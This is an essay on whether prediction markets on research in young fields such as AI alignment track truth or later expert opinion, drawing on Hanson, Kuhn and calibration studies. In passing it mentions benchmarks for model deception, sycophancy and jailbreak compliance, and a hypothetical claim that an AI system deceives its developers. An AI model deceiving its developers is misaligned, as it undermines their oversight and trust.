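# Whether Research-Quality Markets in Young Fields Track Truth or the Field's Later Opinion

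## What is a research-quality market, and what is a pre-paradigmatic field?

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. A research-quality market is a prediction market in which the payout depends on how a paper, claim or research programme later fares, either in a test or in the judgment of experts. When an experiment can check a claim, traders know what will settle their bets. Young fields often have no such experiment. In AI alignment, the study of how to keep highly capable AI systems compatible with human values, many central claims concern systems more capable than any that exist, so bets on those claims can't be settled until experts reach a judgment.

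### How a price forms

A contract might pay $1 if experts later judge a certain paper sound, and nothing otherwise. If it trades at $0.70, a trader who puts the chance of payment at 80 per cent will buy, because she expects to receive 80 cents on average for something that costs 70. Someone who puts the chance at 60 per cent would rather sell. Buying raises the price and selling lowers it, so the price settles where the two balance. This is why people read a price of $0.70 as a probability of 70 per cent.

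Nobody owns a contract at the start, so traders get contracts to sell by buying them in pairs. *Could Gambling Save Science* (Hanson 1990), an early proposal for betting on scientific disputes, illustrates this with a bet on rain. A bank takes $10 and issues two coupons, one worth $10 if it rains on Monday and one worth $10 if it does not. Exactly one of them will pay, so the bank runs no risk. The buyer can keep one coupon and sell the other, and a going price of $3.20 for the rain coupon represents a temporary consensus that the chance of rain is 32 per cent. A bet on the paper works the same way. A doubter pays $1 for a "sound" contract and an "unsound" contract, sells the "sound" one for $0.70, and keeps the "unsound" one at a net cost of 30 cents. If too few people want to trade, an automated market-maker (a program that always offers to buy and sell, at prices it computes from its own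 stock of contracts) can take the other side.

Scientific American's *How prediction markets could forecast the future of science* explained in June 2026 that demand from traders sets the odds on Polymarket and Kalshi, two large online exchanges, rather than experts or the exchanges themselves. How informative a price is therefore depends on who trades. At that time, Polymarket traders gave 2026 a 34 per cent chance of becoming the hottest year on record, close to the 28 per cent in the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather's own projections. Traders seemed less expert in a market on whether the World Health Organization would declare a hantavirus pandemic during 2026. The odds stood at 19 per cent after news of an outbreak on a cruise ship, then fell to 5 per cent as the shock wore off.

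The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that little existing theory supported reading market prices as probabilities. In reply, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, derived conditions under which the price equals the traders' mean belief and showed that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. How close depends mainly on how much traders dislike risk and how widely their beliefs vary.

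Even when this reading of the price is right, the belief it measures is that the contract will pay. In the hantavirus market, payment depended on the World Health Organization declaring a pandemic, but an outbreak can become a pandemic before any official declares it one. Richard Borghesi, who researches prediction markets at the University of South Florida, warned in the Scientific American article that a price may reflect only "the way a contract happens to be written".

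### Four ways to settle a bet on research

Settlement is the event or decision that determines which contracts pay, and a bet's horizon is the time between the bet and its settlement. A bet on research can be settled in broadly four ways.

The oldest way to settle such a bet is to run a test. In about 1651, a group of chemical physicians whom the established physicians kept from teaching in the British schools issued a challenge, which Hanson quotes. They proposed taking 200 or 500 poor people with fevers and pleurisies out of the hospitals and camps, dividing them by lot, letting each side treat half, and counting the funerals, with 300 florins at stake. A modern equivalent is a replication, in which researchers repeat a study to see whether they get the same result. A market that pays out on such a test is experiment-settled. Both sides fix the procedure in advance, and the payout doesn't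 depend on anyone's opinion of the underlying theory. The referee still observes only a result. A count of funerals shows which half fared better but not why, and a sound finding can fail to replicate through bad luck.

A panel of experts can settle the market instead. Its members read the paper and give a verdict, which need not be all or nothing. In Hanson's scheme, if the judges decide 98 per cent in favour of a claim, a $1 contract on it pays 98 cents. The payout then depends on what these particular experts think when they give their verdict, after as much study as their fee pays for.

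The third possibility is to wait for wider opinion, either a community vote or a consensus, meaning what most recognised experts in the field accept at a stated date. Hanson imagined the meteorologist Alfred Wegener opening a market in 1915 on his theory of continental drift, with a body of geologists to judge it a century later. Those geologists would formally be a panel, but after a hundred years they would mainly be reporting what their field had come to believe. Community votes happen much sooner. The Alignment Forum, a site where alignment researchers publish, displayed "2025 Top Fifty: 9%" above Sharkey (2025), *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*. The figure is apparently a forecast of the essay's chances in a later vote on the year's best posts. Markets that pay on a panel's rating, a vote or a later consensus are all judgment-settled.

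Finally, a market can settle on its own trading. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018), in *Self-resolving information markets*, pointed out that an ordinary market needs an outside event to settle it, which doesn't work if the event is too far off or depends on an action nobody took. A self-resolving market instead uses something internal to the trading, in the crudest version its own closing price, with no check against outside events or expert judgment. A trader who can push the closing price up raises her own payout, and she keeps the money whatever is discovered later. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, proposed a less crude design that pays each participant by how close her prediction comes to that of a carefully chosen other participant.

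### Fields without a shared standard

Which of these options a market can use depends on the state of the field, because experts can grade a paper against a common standard only if they have one.

A pre-paradigmatic field is one that does not yet have its first paradigm and is still divided into competing schools. The term comes from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), he described a paradigm as a scientific achievement impressive enough to draw a lasting group of followers away from rival approaches, and open-ended enough to leave them plenty of problems to solve. People trained in the same paradigm share rules and standards and seldom disagree over fundamentals. Kuhn called their work normal science.

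His first example was optics. Between antiquity and the end of the seventeenth century, no view of light won general acceptance. One school held that light was particles given off by bodies, another that it was a change in the medium between the body and the eye, and another that it came from the medium interacting with something the eye emits. Each school emphasized the phenomena its theory explained best, and handled the rest with ad hoc additions or left it for later. Because authors could not assume shared beliefs, each had to rebuild the subject from its foundations and was fairly free to choose which experiments to count. Much of their writing addressed the other schools as much as it addressed nature.

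Research on electricity in the early eighteenth century shows how this would affect a bet. According to Kuhn, there were almost as many views of electricity as there were important experimenters. One group regarded attraction and the generation of charge by friction as fundamental, explained repulsion as a mechanical rebound, and put off studying conduction, which Stephen Gray had only recently discovered. Another group gave attraction and repulsion equal standing. A third thought of electricity as a fluid and considered conduction the most important effect. If a panel had graded a paper on conduction in 1740, members of the friction school would probably have found it marginal, while members of the fluid school would have found it central. The verdict would have depended on who sat on the panel, so a trader would have learned more from the list of panelists than from the paper.

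The fluid school won. Some of its members tried to bottle the fluid, which led to the Leyden jar, an early device for storing charge. Benjamin Franklin's explanation of the jar did the most to make his theory the paradigm, although the theory never fully explained the repulsion between two negatively charged bodies. Kuhn argues that a winning theory must look better than its competitors but never explains everything. Most electricians converted, and the profession ignored the rest. Franklin wrote that Nollet, the most influential electrician on the Continent at mid-century, "lived to see himself the last of his Sect", apart from one pupil.

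Settling a bet after a long time has both an advantage and a drawback. Kuhn thought electrical research became far more effective once the argument over fundamentals stopped, so a panel judging the bet in 1780 would have known a good deal that a panel in 1740 did not. But almost everyone on the later panel would have been trained in the winning view.

A field's age does not determine whether it is pre-paradigmatic. Optics went without a paradigm for two thousand years, while biochemistry arose by the division and recombination of mature specialties, so Kuhn listed it as an exception to his pattern. Sharkey's essay makes a similar case for mechanistic interpretability, a young branch of AI research that tries to work out how neural networks compute their outputs. He argues that it was never pre-paradigmatic because it took its concepts, methods and idea of a legitimate contribution from computational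 neuroscience. But he grants that someone who regards it as a branch of machine learning could well reach the opposite conclusion, and he lists among its unsolved problems the lack of a satisfactory definition of a "feature", one of its basic objects. The label is evidently a matter of degree. Kuhn admitted in his preface that his line between the pre- and post-paradigm periods was much too schematic, since each early school has something much like a paradigm of its own.

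### AI alignment

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, defines AI alignment as the technical problem of ensuring that the objectives and behaviour of highly capable systems stay acceptably compatible with human values, even under the worst conditions, under attack, and in situations unlike their training. He uses "AI safety" for the wider effort to prevent harm from AI, including organisational processes and regulation. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, instead separate three ideals of alignment: that a system reliably does what its developers and users want, that it does not create or worsen harmful social trends, and that future systems do not pursue goals of their own against human interests. They trace the phrase "AI alignment" to research around 2016 on the third ideal, which is also the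 closest to Navaie's definition. The ideals can conflict. For example, making a model state fewer falsehoods is progress on reliability, but researchers who fear an AI takeover may object that it also makes the model more competent.

*Pre-paradigmatic*, a note on the problems of a research group called Dovetail, reports that researchers often call both alignment in general and agent foundations, its most theoretical branch, pre-paradigmatic because they have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods. It adds that they do broadly agree on the cluster of problems that a paradigm would have to address. In June 2025, Sharkey wrote that people often called mechanistic interpretability pre-paradigmatic too, and he disputed that claim.

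The description fits some parts of the field much better than others. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten failures because public benchmarks already measure them. These included deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules). AI agents proposed training methods, and a separate evaluator scored the results. For all ten failures, the top-ranked method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. A market on whether a given method will pass such a test could settle by experiment within days. The authors acknowledge that the benchmarks are proxies, so the contract would pay based on a score, without establishing whether the model is safe.

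Other parts of the field have nothing comparable. Chen and colleagues set aside scalable oversight (how people can supervise AI work that they cannot fully check) and the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, because success there is hard to measure. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that alignment research contains many "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith distinguishes empirical alignment research, which looks to him like normal science, from conceptual research, where people have to rely on just thinking about the question. He considers humanity's record of reaching consensus and making clear progress much weaker in domains of the second kind, such as philosophy and futurism. A market on conceptual alignment research would almost have to be settled by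 judgment.

### What the price estimates

The $0.70 price in the earlier example could be an estimate of the chance that the paper is sound, or of the chance that experts will call it sound. The contract pays out only on the experts' verdict. If experts reliably approve sound papers and reject unsound ones, the distinction hardly matters, because the best way to predict their verdict is to find out whether the paper is sound.

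Predicting the panel's verdict differs from predicting the truth when traders expect the experts to err and can foresee the direction. Suppose a trader is 90 per cent sure that a paper is sound but thinks the panel has only a 40 per cent chance of judging it so, because its approach is out of favour. If the contract trades at $0.70, she should sell, for an expected profit of 30 cents per contract, even though she believes the paper is sound.

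The date of settlement can also determine whether a contract pays. A contract that pays if physicists accept that light is a wave would have paid nothing in the eighteenth century, when Newton's *Opticks* supplied the paradigm and physicists took light to be material corpuscles. By the late nineteenth century, after the work of Young and Fresnel, it would have paid in full. Physicists now describe photons, which behave in some respects like waves and in others like particles, so judges today would have to argue about the wording. An eighteenth-century trader who suspected the truth about diffraction and interference, but whose contract settled in her lifetime, would have made money by betting against the wave claim.

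She would at least have known she was betting against her own opinion. If the traders and the judges share a mistake, nobody has a reason to bet against it. The paper trades high, the panel approves it and the contracts pay out, so the market's record looks excellent despite the mistake.

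## Why would anyone settle a bet on science by later opinion?

Scientists already depend on the judgment of other experts, who usually give it long before anyone can tell whether the work was right. Hanson began his 1990 proposal with this complaint. He argued that publications, grants and tenure follow what insiders think today, so academics do well mainly by telling a good story. A researcher who later proves right may earn some credit, but that is little help after failing to get tenure. Hanson expected disliked people who are usually right to prosper only in the most experimental fields, where feedback is direct and frequent. A bet on later opinion still pays people for agreeing with experts, but those experts have had more time to find out whether the work was right.

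When the outcome of a bet is soon plain to see, no experts are needed to judge it. Hanson's example was Piers Corbyn, a London astrophysicist who could not interest academic meteorologists in his theory of long-term weather cycles. From June 1988 Corbyn bet against the bookmaker William Hill, which took its odds from the British weather service. Hanson reported that over six months Corbyn won 80 per cent of about 25 bets a month, and put the probability of this happening by chance at between one in 200 and one in 10<sup>20</sup>, depending on how independent the bets were. Whether continents move cannot be settled as quickly as a bet on the weather, so for such questions Hanson needed another way to decide who had been right.

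He found it by defining progress in terms of where opinion ends up. When a well-posed question has a handful of possible answers, such as whether the Earth is basically spherical, enough study and evidence eventually make one answer look best to almost anyone who considers it carefully. Progress can then mean the rate at which scientific opinion converges on that answer. Researchers deserve credit for pushing opinion towards it, more credit if they did so against a majority, and a loss if they pushed the wrong way. Bets already reward people this way. Someone who pays 20 cents for a contract that eventually pays $1 gains 80 cents, while someone who waits until the price reaches 90 cents gains only 10.

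Hanson's case for settling bets by eventual opinion was practical. Any incentive scheme needs some arbiter of quality, and he found it hard to think of a better estimate of truth to base academic rewards on. Peer review also has arbiters, anonymous reviewers who take no personal risk. Hanson did not claim that the eventual opinion is the truth. He quoted the philosopher Charles Peirce, who held that by truth we mean the opinion that all who investigate are fated to reach, and then set the question aside.

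The argument works only if opinions converge because of evidence. In decision theory, ideal reasoners who start with different beliefs, none of them certain, come to agree if they keep seeing the same relevant evidence. Hanson added that real people also tend to conform, and often agree faster than decision theory would justify. Conformity makes a contract more likely to settle, but makes the settlement weaker evidence of who was right.

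### How the judging would work

In Hanson's scheme, a formal verdict is a last resort. Whoever opens the market writes the claim and finds an organisation that agrees to judge it at some date if anyone still needs a verdict. Before judging begins, the banks that issued the contracts cover the judges' fee by cutting the value of every contract by some percentage, up to a limit fixed in advance. Traders can avoid the cut by selling first, which Hanson called settling out of court. Most should do so as the dispute fades and the price approaches zero or a dollar.

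A small market cannot pay for careful judging this way. In Hanson's example, two people have $10 at stake, the rules give the judge at most 10 per cent, and the judge wants $5. Hanson proposed an "audit lottery", in which the bank gambles the whole $10 for a chance at $50 (one chance in five, at fair odds). If the gamble fails, every contract becomes worthless and nobody has to judge. If it succeeds, 10 per cent of the $50 covers the judge's $5 fee. Traders can expect the same payout on average, with more risk.

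Judges may be careless or biased, so Hanson added an appeals market on the same claim, which a separate group would judge much later or for a much higher fee. After the first verdict, some money goes into bets that the appeal will uphold it. The first judges hold these bets, so they lose money if the later group disagrees. Traders could also compare prices for one claim under different judges. In the eighteenth-century dispute over electricity, two identical contracts, one judged by the friction school and the other by the fluid school, would probably have traded at very different prices, showing how much the choice of panel mattered. The prices would not differ in this way if every available panel shared the same assumption.

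Traders can also profit before any verdict. Hanson imagined a laboratory that spends about $300,000 to find out whether the electron neutrino's mass exceeds a certain value. The market price implies a 4 per cent chance, but the experiment's results imply at most 0.1 per cent. The laboratory bets against a high mass, publishes its result and spends a few months convincing people that the experiment is solid. It starts selling when the price has dropped to 0.7 per cent, and makes $400,000. This income depends on persuading other traders. Hanson wrote that if the laboratory had failed to do so, it would have had to quit at a loss or hold out for the long term.

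### Waiting a century, and asking historians

Hanson's later versions delay the verdict further. In *Fixing Academia Via Prediction Markets*, Hanson (2014) suggested stating a claim in clear, abstract language and betting on the academic consensus about it in a century or two. If no strong consensus exists by then, the bet is void. He preferred abstract claims because they are what funders care about. A bet on one specific experiment leaves judges little room for corruption, but a funder who subsidises it is mostly paying the people who run that experiment. For a broad question, the funder would subsidise an automated market-maker, which loses money only to traders who move the price towards the final verdict. Hanson expected some politics over who qualifies to judge. Good judges would need to know the field, and enough history to understand what the question meant when someone first asked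 it.

He also came to doubt that many funders would pay for accurate beliefs. He thought students, journalists and patrons mostly want association with impressive people from academics. He therefore designed contracts on the prestige that future historians would judge each paper to have deserved. In *How To Fund Prestige Science*, he proposed that every paper should have a small chance of being randomly selected for evaluation after about 30 years. Historians would then rank each selected paper against others of its time, considering the importance of its topic, the truth and novelty of its claims, the strength of its arguments, its influence, and the influence it could have had with more attention. Several groups, unaware of each other, would do this using different approaches, and the median of their rankings would become the official rank. Trades would be conditional on selection, so the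 price would estimate the rank a paper would get if historians examined it, and a low chance of selection would not by itself make the price low.

After another 30 years, a later generation would re-evaluate some of the historians' rankings, with perhaps a one-in-three chance for any given historian. Traders in today's markets would bet on how far that generation will agree with the historians.

Random selection and compound interest make the scheme affordable. In *Shoulda-Listened Futures*, a variant for authors who feel neglected, Hanson calculated that $1 saved at a 3 per cent real return grows to $19 in a century. If each author pays $10 and historians examine one work in a hundred, the historians can spend about $20,000 on each work they examine. They would divide a fixed total of attention among the works, so they could not favour the authors who funded them by rating every work highly.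 *Intellectual Prestige Futures* specifies that influence in the wrong direction might count against an author.

Academics would care about such prices because, as Hanson pointed out in *More Academic Prestige Futures*, they usually defend their prestige as a sign of contribution to knowledge. A university that hires people the market ranks low would have to explain why its members, if they know better, are not buying those people's contracts.

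It is not yet clear that historians can do the job. Hanson suggested testing this by having several independent teams rank papers from a century or two ago, seeing how closely they agree, and perhaps repeating the exercise a decade later to see how far the rankings drift. Close agreement would make the contracts easier to trade, although teams with similar training could make the same mistake. One reader of *Shoulda-Listened Futures* doubted that an American loyalist of the late 1700s would get a fairer hearing today than at the time, because later generations admire the winners of historical battles. Using independent teams doesn't remove that problem, since all of them belong to those later generations. Hanson tries to counter it by telling historians to consider the influence a paper should have had, but they would still have to recognise merit in work that their own teachers probably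 ignored.

### Continental drift

Hanson's main example in 1990 was Wegener's theory of continental drift, published in 1915. Contemporaries considered it impossible, and Wegener died an intellectual outcast in 1930. Geologists began to take the theory seriously only in the 1960s, and now accept it. Hanson imagined Wegener offering a small bet at one to four, thereby claiming at least a 20 per cent chance of vindication. His opponents would have had to leave that estimate unchallenged or risk money to lower it, and could not have suppressed him by silence or ridicule alone.

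Suppose one trader buys an "accepted" contract in 1915 for $0.20 and another buys the matching "not accepted" contract for $0.80. Assume also that the judges give an all-or-nothing verdict based on the opinion of their time, and that the stakes earn no interest.

| Settlement | Geologists' view | Who receives $1 | Winner's return per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | Rejected | The doubter, who paid $0.80 | 1.5% |
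| 1950 | Still rejected | The doubter, who paid $0.80 | 0.6% |
| 1970 | Accepted | Wegener's supporter, who paid $0.20 | 3.0% |

The continents were moving the whole time, but a geologist who was certain of this in 1915 would have lost money on either of the earlier contracts unless she also foresaw how slowly her colleagues would accept it and bet against her own belief. Only the 1970 contract would have paid her for knowing the geology, and a fivefold gain over 55 years is just 3 per cent a year.

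Nobody in 1915 could have known that 1950 would be too early to settle the bet and that 1970 would be late enough. Hanson's century leaves a generous margin, and nobody has to hold a contract for that long. He noted that Wegener, or his children, could have sold once the evidence turned in the theory's favor and the price rose. But Wegener died three decades before that happened. Until the evidence turned, his contracts would have been worth whatever other traders expected them to pay eventually, and those traders would mostly have taken advice from geologists who rejected the theory. Hanson admitted that someone who must wait decades for other investors to recognize their mistake may prefer to quit, and that a determined trader could exploit this by pushing the price one way and holding it there.

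The example also benefits from hindsight, because Wegener turned out to be right. A market in 1915 would have listed many other rejected theories, most of which presumably stayed rejected. It would have helped science only if its prices had distinguished Wegener's theory from the rest.

### Do prices mean anything over decades?

In *Prediction Markets for Science*, Thicke (2017) argued that prices in long-running markets mean very little, because they drift towards 50 per cent and the markets attract too little trading to react properly to new information. He also objected that contracts must turn theories into measurable outcomes, which can distort them, and that profitable markets could damage existing scientific institutions. He concluded that markets "would have been of little use to Wegener".

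The drift occurs because bets tie up traders' money. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if a die lands on six is trading at $0.20, when it should cost about $0.17. A trader can buy the other side for $0.80. That side is worth $0.83 on average, so she expects to gain about 4 per cent. She takes the bet if the die is rolled tomorrow, but not if the roll is five years off and she can earn more than 4 per cent elsewhere in the meantime. Correcting an error in the other direction ties up less money. If the price falls below $0.16, a trader can expect the same 4 per cent by buying the contract itself. The price can therefore stay three cents too high, but less than one cent too low.

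Page and Clemen (2013) worked this out in general in *Do Prediction Markets Produce Well-Calibrated Probability Forecasts?* A trader who thinks a contract priced at *p* will pay with probability *q* buys only if *q* is greater than *p*β, and sells only if *q* is less than 1 − (1 − *p*)β. Here β is the amount she must expect back per dollar staked, which grows with the wait. Between these limits she stays out. The more expensive side of a bet ties up more money, so under fairly general conditions more of its potential buyers stay out, and the price moves towards 50 per cent.

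They then checked 1,787 markets on Intrade, an online exchange, that each ran for about a month or more. Contracts priced at $0.20 paid 15.3 per cent of the time, and those priced at $0.80 paid 87.4 per cent of the time. The gap between price and payout rate was larger when more than 100 days remained. These errors are moderate, but the longest market in the sample lasted 649 days. The formula suggests much larger errors for a contract on Wegener's theory of continental drift. A trader who wanted 3 per cent a year over the 55 years to 1970 would need about $5.08 back for each dollar. If she gave the theory a 5 per cent chance, she would neither buy nor sell at any price between 1 cent and 81 cents, so an observer could infer almost nothing about traders' beliefs from a price of 50 cents.

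Hanson answered Thicke within the year in *Compare Institutions To Institutions, Not To Perfection* (2017), comparing him to someone who recommends a rowboat over a helicopter because the helicopter is slower than teleportation. He argued that every institution can more easily reward accurate short-term predictions than long-term ones, so the difficulty doesn't show that markets do worse than peer review. He also argued that a known distortion does no harm, because a reader can reverse it, and that the distortion shrinks in a combinatorial market, which splits questions into a great many small outcomes whose probabilities must add up to one.

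The die shows how that second reply works. If all six faces traded at $0.20, anyone could buy a complete set from the bank for $1 and immediately sell the pieces for $1.20. Traders would do this until the six prices added up to $1 again, without waiting for the roll. But a bet on whether geologists will accept Wegener's theory has only two outcomes, and prices of $0.20 and $0.80 already add up to $1, so the reply helps only if someone has linked the question to many others.

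Reversing the distortion requires knowing its size. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, measured it using 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. The measure, θ, equals 1 when prices match outcomes and exceeds 1 when prices are too close to 50 per cent. On Kalshi, its average rose from 0.99 in the last hour before settlement to 1.32 more than a month before. For a price *p*, the corrected probability is *p*<sup>θ</sup> / (*p*<sup>θ</sup> + (1 − *p*)<sup>θ</sup>), so an average 70-cent contract more than a month from settlement implies a probability of about 75 per cent. But the correction varies widely by subject, and at the same distance 70 cents implies about 81 per cent in politics and 69 per cent in entertainment. Correcting a century-long market on science would require a record of many such markets that had already settled, which nobody will have for a very long time. Even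 with that record, a formula could not supply information that traders had never bothered to collect.

Hanson had a better answer in his 1990 paper, although he did not use it against Thicke. Page and Clemen's model assumes that stakes earn no interest. In Hanson's original scheme, traders could bet with shares or bonds, which keep earning until the bet is settled. This removes most of the reason for the drift, but not the lack of trading. With stakes in shares, a trader who spots the overpriced die contract earns 4 per cent more than the stock market over the whole life of the bet. Over a century, that is about 0.04 per cent a year, too little to pay for much research into geology.

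In *Who's afraid of prediction markets?* (2018), the statistician Andrew Gelman found Hanson's main charge against Thicke unfair, since Thicke's subtitle asks whether the cure is worse than the disease, which compares markets with the status quo. But he found no evidence in Thicke's article that the cure *is* worse, and agreed with Hanson that Thicke's objections were more theoretical than actual. Hanson's reply had no data either. The kind of comparison Hanson asked for does exist for elections. In *Prediction Market Accuracy in the Long Run*, Berg, Nelson and Rietz (2008) compared national polls with the Iowa Electronic Markets for the American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004, and reported that the markets outperformed the polls at longer horizons as well as on election eve. But an election has a fixed date and a public count, so we can infer little from this about a verdict from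 geologists in 2015.

Hanson is right that Thicke's objection gives no reason to prefer peer review, which failed Wegener for decades, but Thicke is also right that a market price shouldn't be trusted much as a probability when the verdict is a century away. A funder could accept both points and pay for the market as a cheap extra source of opinion without relying on its price.

### When no consensus forms

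Hanson's century-long contracts are void if the field has reached no strong consensus by the settlement date, and traders get their stakes back. The price therefore estimates the chance that the field will accept the claim if it reaches a consensus. Suppose traders expect a 10 per cent chance that experts will accept a claim, a 5 per cent chance that they will reject it, and an 85 per cent chance that they will still be arguing. Only the first two outcomes count, so a contract that pays $1 on acceptance trades at about 10/15, or $0.67. This price leaves out the most likely outcome, which is no consensus, so a reader who wants the overall chance of acceptance also needs a second market on whether a consensus will form.

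The price can also mislead when one answer is easier to establish than the other. For example, a claim in AI alignment might be that a certain kind of system will deceive its developers. A dramatic incident may convince everyone if the claim is true, but if it is false, researchers may argue indefinitely about whether they have looked hard enough. Suppose traders give the claim a 30 per cent chance of being true, and expect a consensus to form half the time if it is true but only 5 per cent of the time if it is false. Assuming that any consensus is correct, the contract trades at about $0.81, although every trader thinks the claim is probably false.

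Hanson thought voiding was useful to funders because, as he wrote in 2014, the lack of a later consensus would usually be a good sign that research in that area was less valuable. The rule therefore steers money towards topics where people will find something out. This reasoning is plausible for questions that are too vague to answer, but much less so for a field that still lacks the methods to answer them. Optics went without a consensus for two thousand years, and the nature of light was worth studying throughout. Carlsmith points out that humanity has a weak record of reaching agreement in domains like conceptual alignment research, which suggests that many contracts there would end in refunds. A trader who worked hard on such a question would usually get her stake back and nothing for the work, so she would do better to study something else, however much the question mattered.

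In 1990 Hanson considered letting judges declare a question too vague to settle. He noted that this fails if opinions never converge and it never becomes clear that they won't, and that a deadline would solve the problem but have some other drawback. He also warned that many old controversies may never have been resolved, because later scientists stopped thinking that the concepts made sense. This is a particular risk in a pre-paradigmatic field, where a contract may still be open after researchers have abandoned the terms it was written in.

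A void contract pays nobody for being wrong, but the rule can still reward wrong bets if a field agrees too early. According to Hanson, geologists in 1930 had a consensus against continental drift, so a contract settled that year would have made a full payment to everyone who had bet against Wegener.

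## What does the price measure when experts settle the bet?

When experts settle the bet, how closely the price follows the truth depends on how often they accept false claims and how often they reject true ones. A simple model with invented numbers illustrates this, though it leaves out much of what happens in a real market.

### A model of the price

Let *s* be the probability that the field will accept a claim if it is true, and *f* the probability that the field will accept it if it is false. Let *p* be the probability that traders give to the claim being true. A contract that pays $1 on acceptance can pay in two ways. The claim may be true and win acceptance, which has probability *s*·*p*, or it may be false and win acceptance anyway, which has probability *f*·(1 − *p*). The contract is worth the sum of the two:

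price = *s*·*p* + *f*·(1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*)·*p*

The price is *f* if traders are certain that the claim is false and *s* if they are certain that it is true. Between these limits, the price moves by only *s* − *f* times the change in their confidence.

This assumes that the claim is plainly true or false and that the field will definitely give an all-or-nothing verdict. It also assumes that traders agree on all three probabilities, care only about expected profit and lose nothing by waiting. The judges must ignore the price, and *s* and *f* must stay fixed whatever traders find out. The last assumption is often wrong, because a researcher who publishes a decisive experiment may convince the judges as well as the traders, which raises *s*.

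Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, proposed a market that fits this arithmetic. A group of arbiters votes on what happened, and each contract pays the fraction who vote yes. A trader therefore values a contract at the fraction of yes votes she expects, rather than at the probability of the event. In their example, the arbiters vote on whether the Democratic presidential candidate leads the polls at the end of the month. One arbiter in ten reads only conservative news, which always reports a Republican lead, and another one in ten reads only liberal news, which always reports a Democratic lead. If the rest read accurate news, *s* is 0.90 and *f* is 0.10. The market in the example closes at $0.89. The formula implies that the traders are almost 99 per cent sure of a Democratic lead, so reading the price as an 89 per cent probability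 would understate their confidence.

The table gives the price, rounded to the cent, in three imaginary fields.

| Traders' probability that the claim is true | Reliable field (*s* = 0.90, *f* = 0.10) | Near-random field (*s* = 0.55, *f* = 0.45) | Lenient field (*s* = 0.85, *f* = 0.70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | $0.14 | $0.46 | $0.71 |
| 0.30 | $0.34 | $0.48 | $0.75 |
| 0.80 | $0.74 | $0.53 | $0.82 |
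| 0.95 | $0.86 | $0.55 | $0.84 |

Suppose new evidence raises the traders' confidence in a claim from 0.3 to 0.8. In the reliable field, the price rises from $0.34 to $0.74. In the near-random field, it rises only from $0.48 to $0.53, which an observer could easily mistake for noise.

In the lenient field, a trader can profit by buying contracts on a claim she is 95 per cent sure is false. She expects each contract to pay 0.05 × 0.85 + 0.95 × 0.70, or about 71 cents, so she should buy at any lower price. If she buys at 60 cents, she helps push the price up. She would pay at most 5 cents for a contract that paid out on the truth.

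The gap between *s* and *f* also affects what traders try to find out. Suppose a claim in the near-random field has an even chance of being true, so the contract trades at 50 cents. A trader who privately establishes that the claim is true expects the contract to pay 55 cents, a profit of 5 cents. A trader who learns how the judges will vote makes 50 cents, ten times as much, so traders have more reason to study the judges than the claim. In the reliable field, knowing the truth would earn 40 cents, nearly as much as knowing the verdict.

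### What calibration leaves out

People usually evaluate a prediction market by its calibration, the match between its probabilities and how often the contracts pay out. If contracts priced at $0.70 pay out 70 per cent of the time, the market is well calibrated. Calibration is a good test of whether traders can predict the settlement, but it can't show whether the settlement was right.

If a field accepts 70 per cent of true claims and 60 per cent of false ones, then out of 50 true and 50 false claims it will accept 35 true ones and 30 false ones. Traders who foresee every verdict will price those 65 claims at $1 and the other 35 at $0, and every contract will settle as they predicted. But their prices will match the truth on only 55 claims (the 35 true ones the field accepted and the 20 false ones it rejected), compared with about 50 for tossing a coin.

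Traders who know which claims are true but can't foresee individual verdicts price the true claims at $0.70 and the false ones at $0.60, and they are also perfectly calibrated. A common way to tell calibrated forecasters apart is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, where lower is better. The traders who foresaw the verdicts score 0, and the traders who know the whole truth score 0.225. Someone who knows nothing about any particular claim, and prices them all at the field's overall acceptance rate of $0.65, scores 0.2275, so knowing the truth about every claim improves the score by only 0.0025.

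Wrong settlements also happen in ordinary prediction markets. In *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a Polymarket contract on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April 2025, which drew about $7 million in trading. In March someone prematurely proposed settling it as Yes, and someone else challenged the proposal. Polymarket sends such disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, and the contract settled as Yes although no qualifying agreement existed. Liu and colleagues point out that when a vote is final, its result defines the correct outcome. A calibration study that took its outcomes from settlements would therefore count everyone who had bought Yes as correct.

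Outsiders could catch this mistake because public evidence showed there was no deal yet. If a panel wrongly accepts an untestable claim about future AI systems, nobody has comparable evidence to check it against.

### Working back from the price

If *s* and *f* are known, anyone can recover the traders' belief by rearranging the formula:

*p* = (price − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

A price of $0.53 in the near-random field gives 0.08 / 0.10, or 80 per cent. Epidemiologists use the same formula, called the Rogan-Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In their version, *s* is the test's sensitivity (the share of infected people who test positive) and *f* is its false-positive rate.

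*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) applies the estimator to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant women, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. In an earlier comparison with a more reliable laboratory test, a rapid test of this kind detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these errors reduces the estimated share of women with HIV from 5.3 to 2.4 per cent, since many of the positives were probably false.

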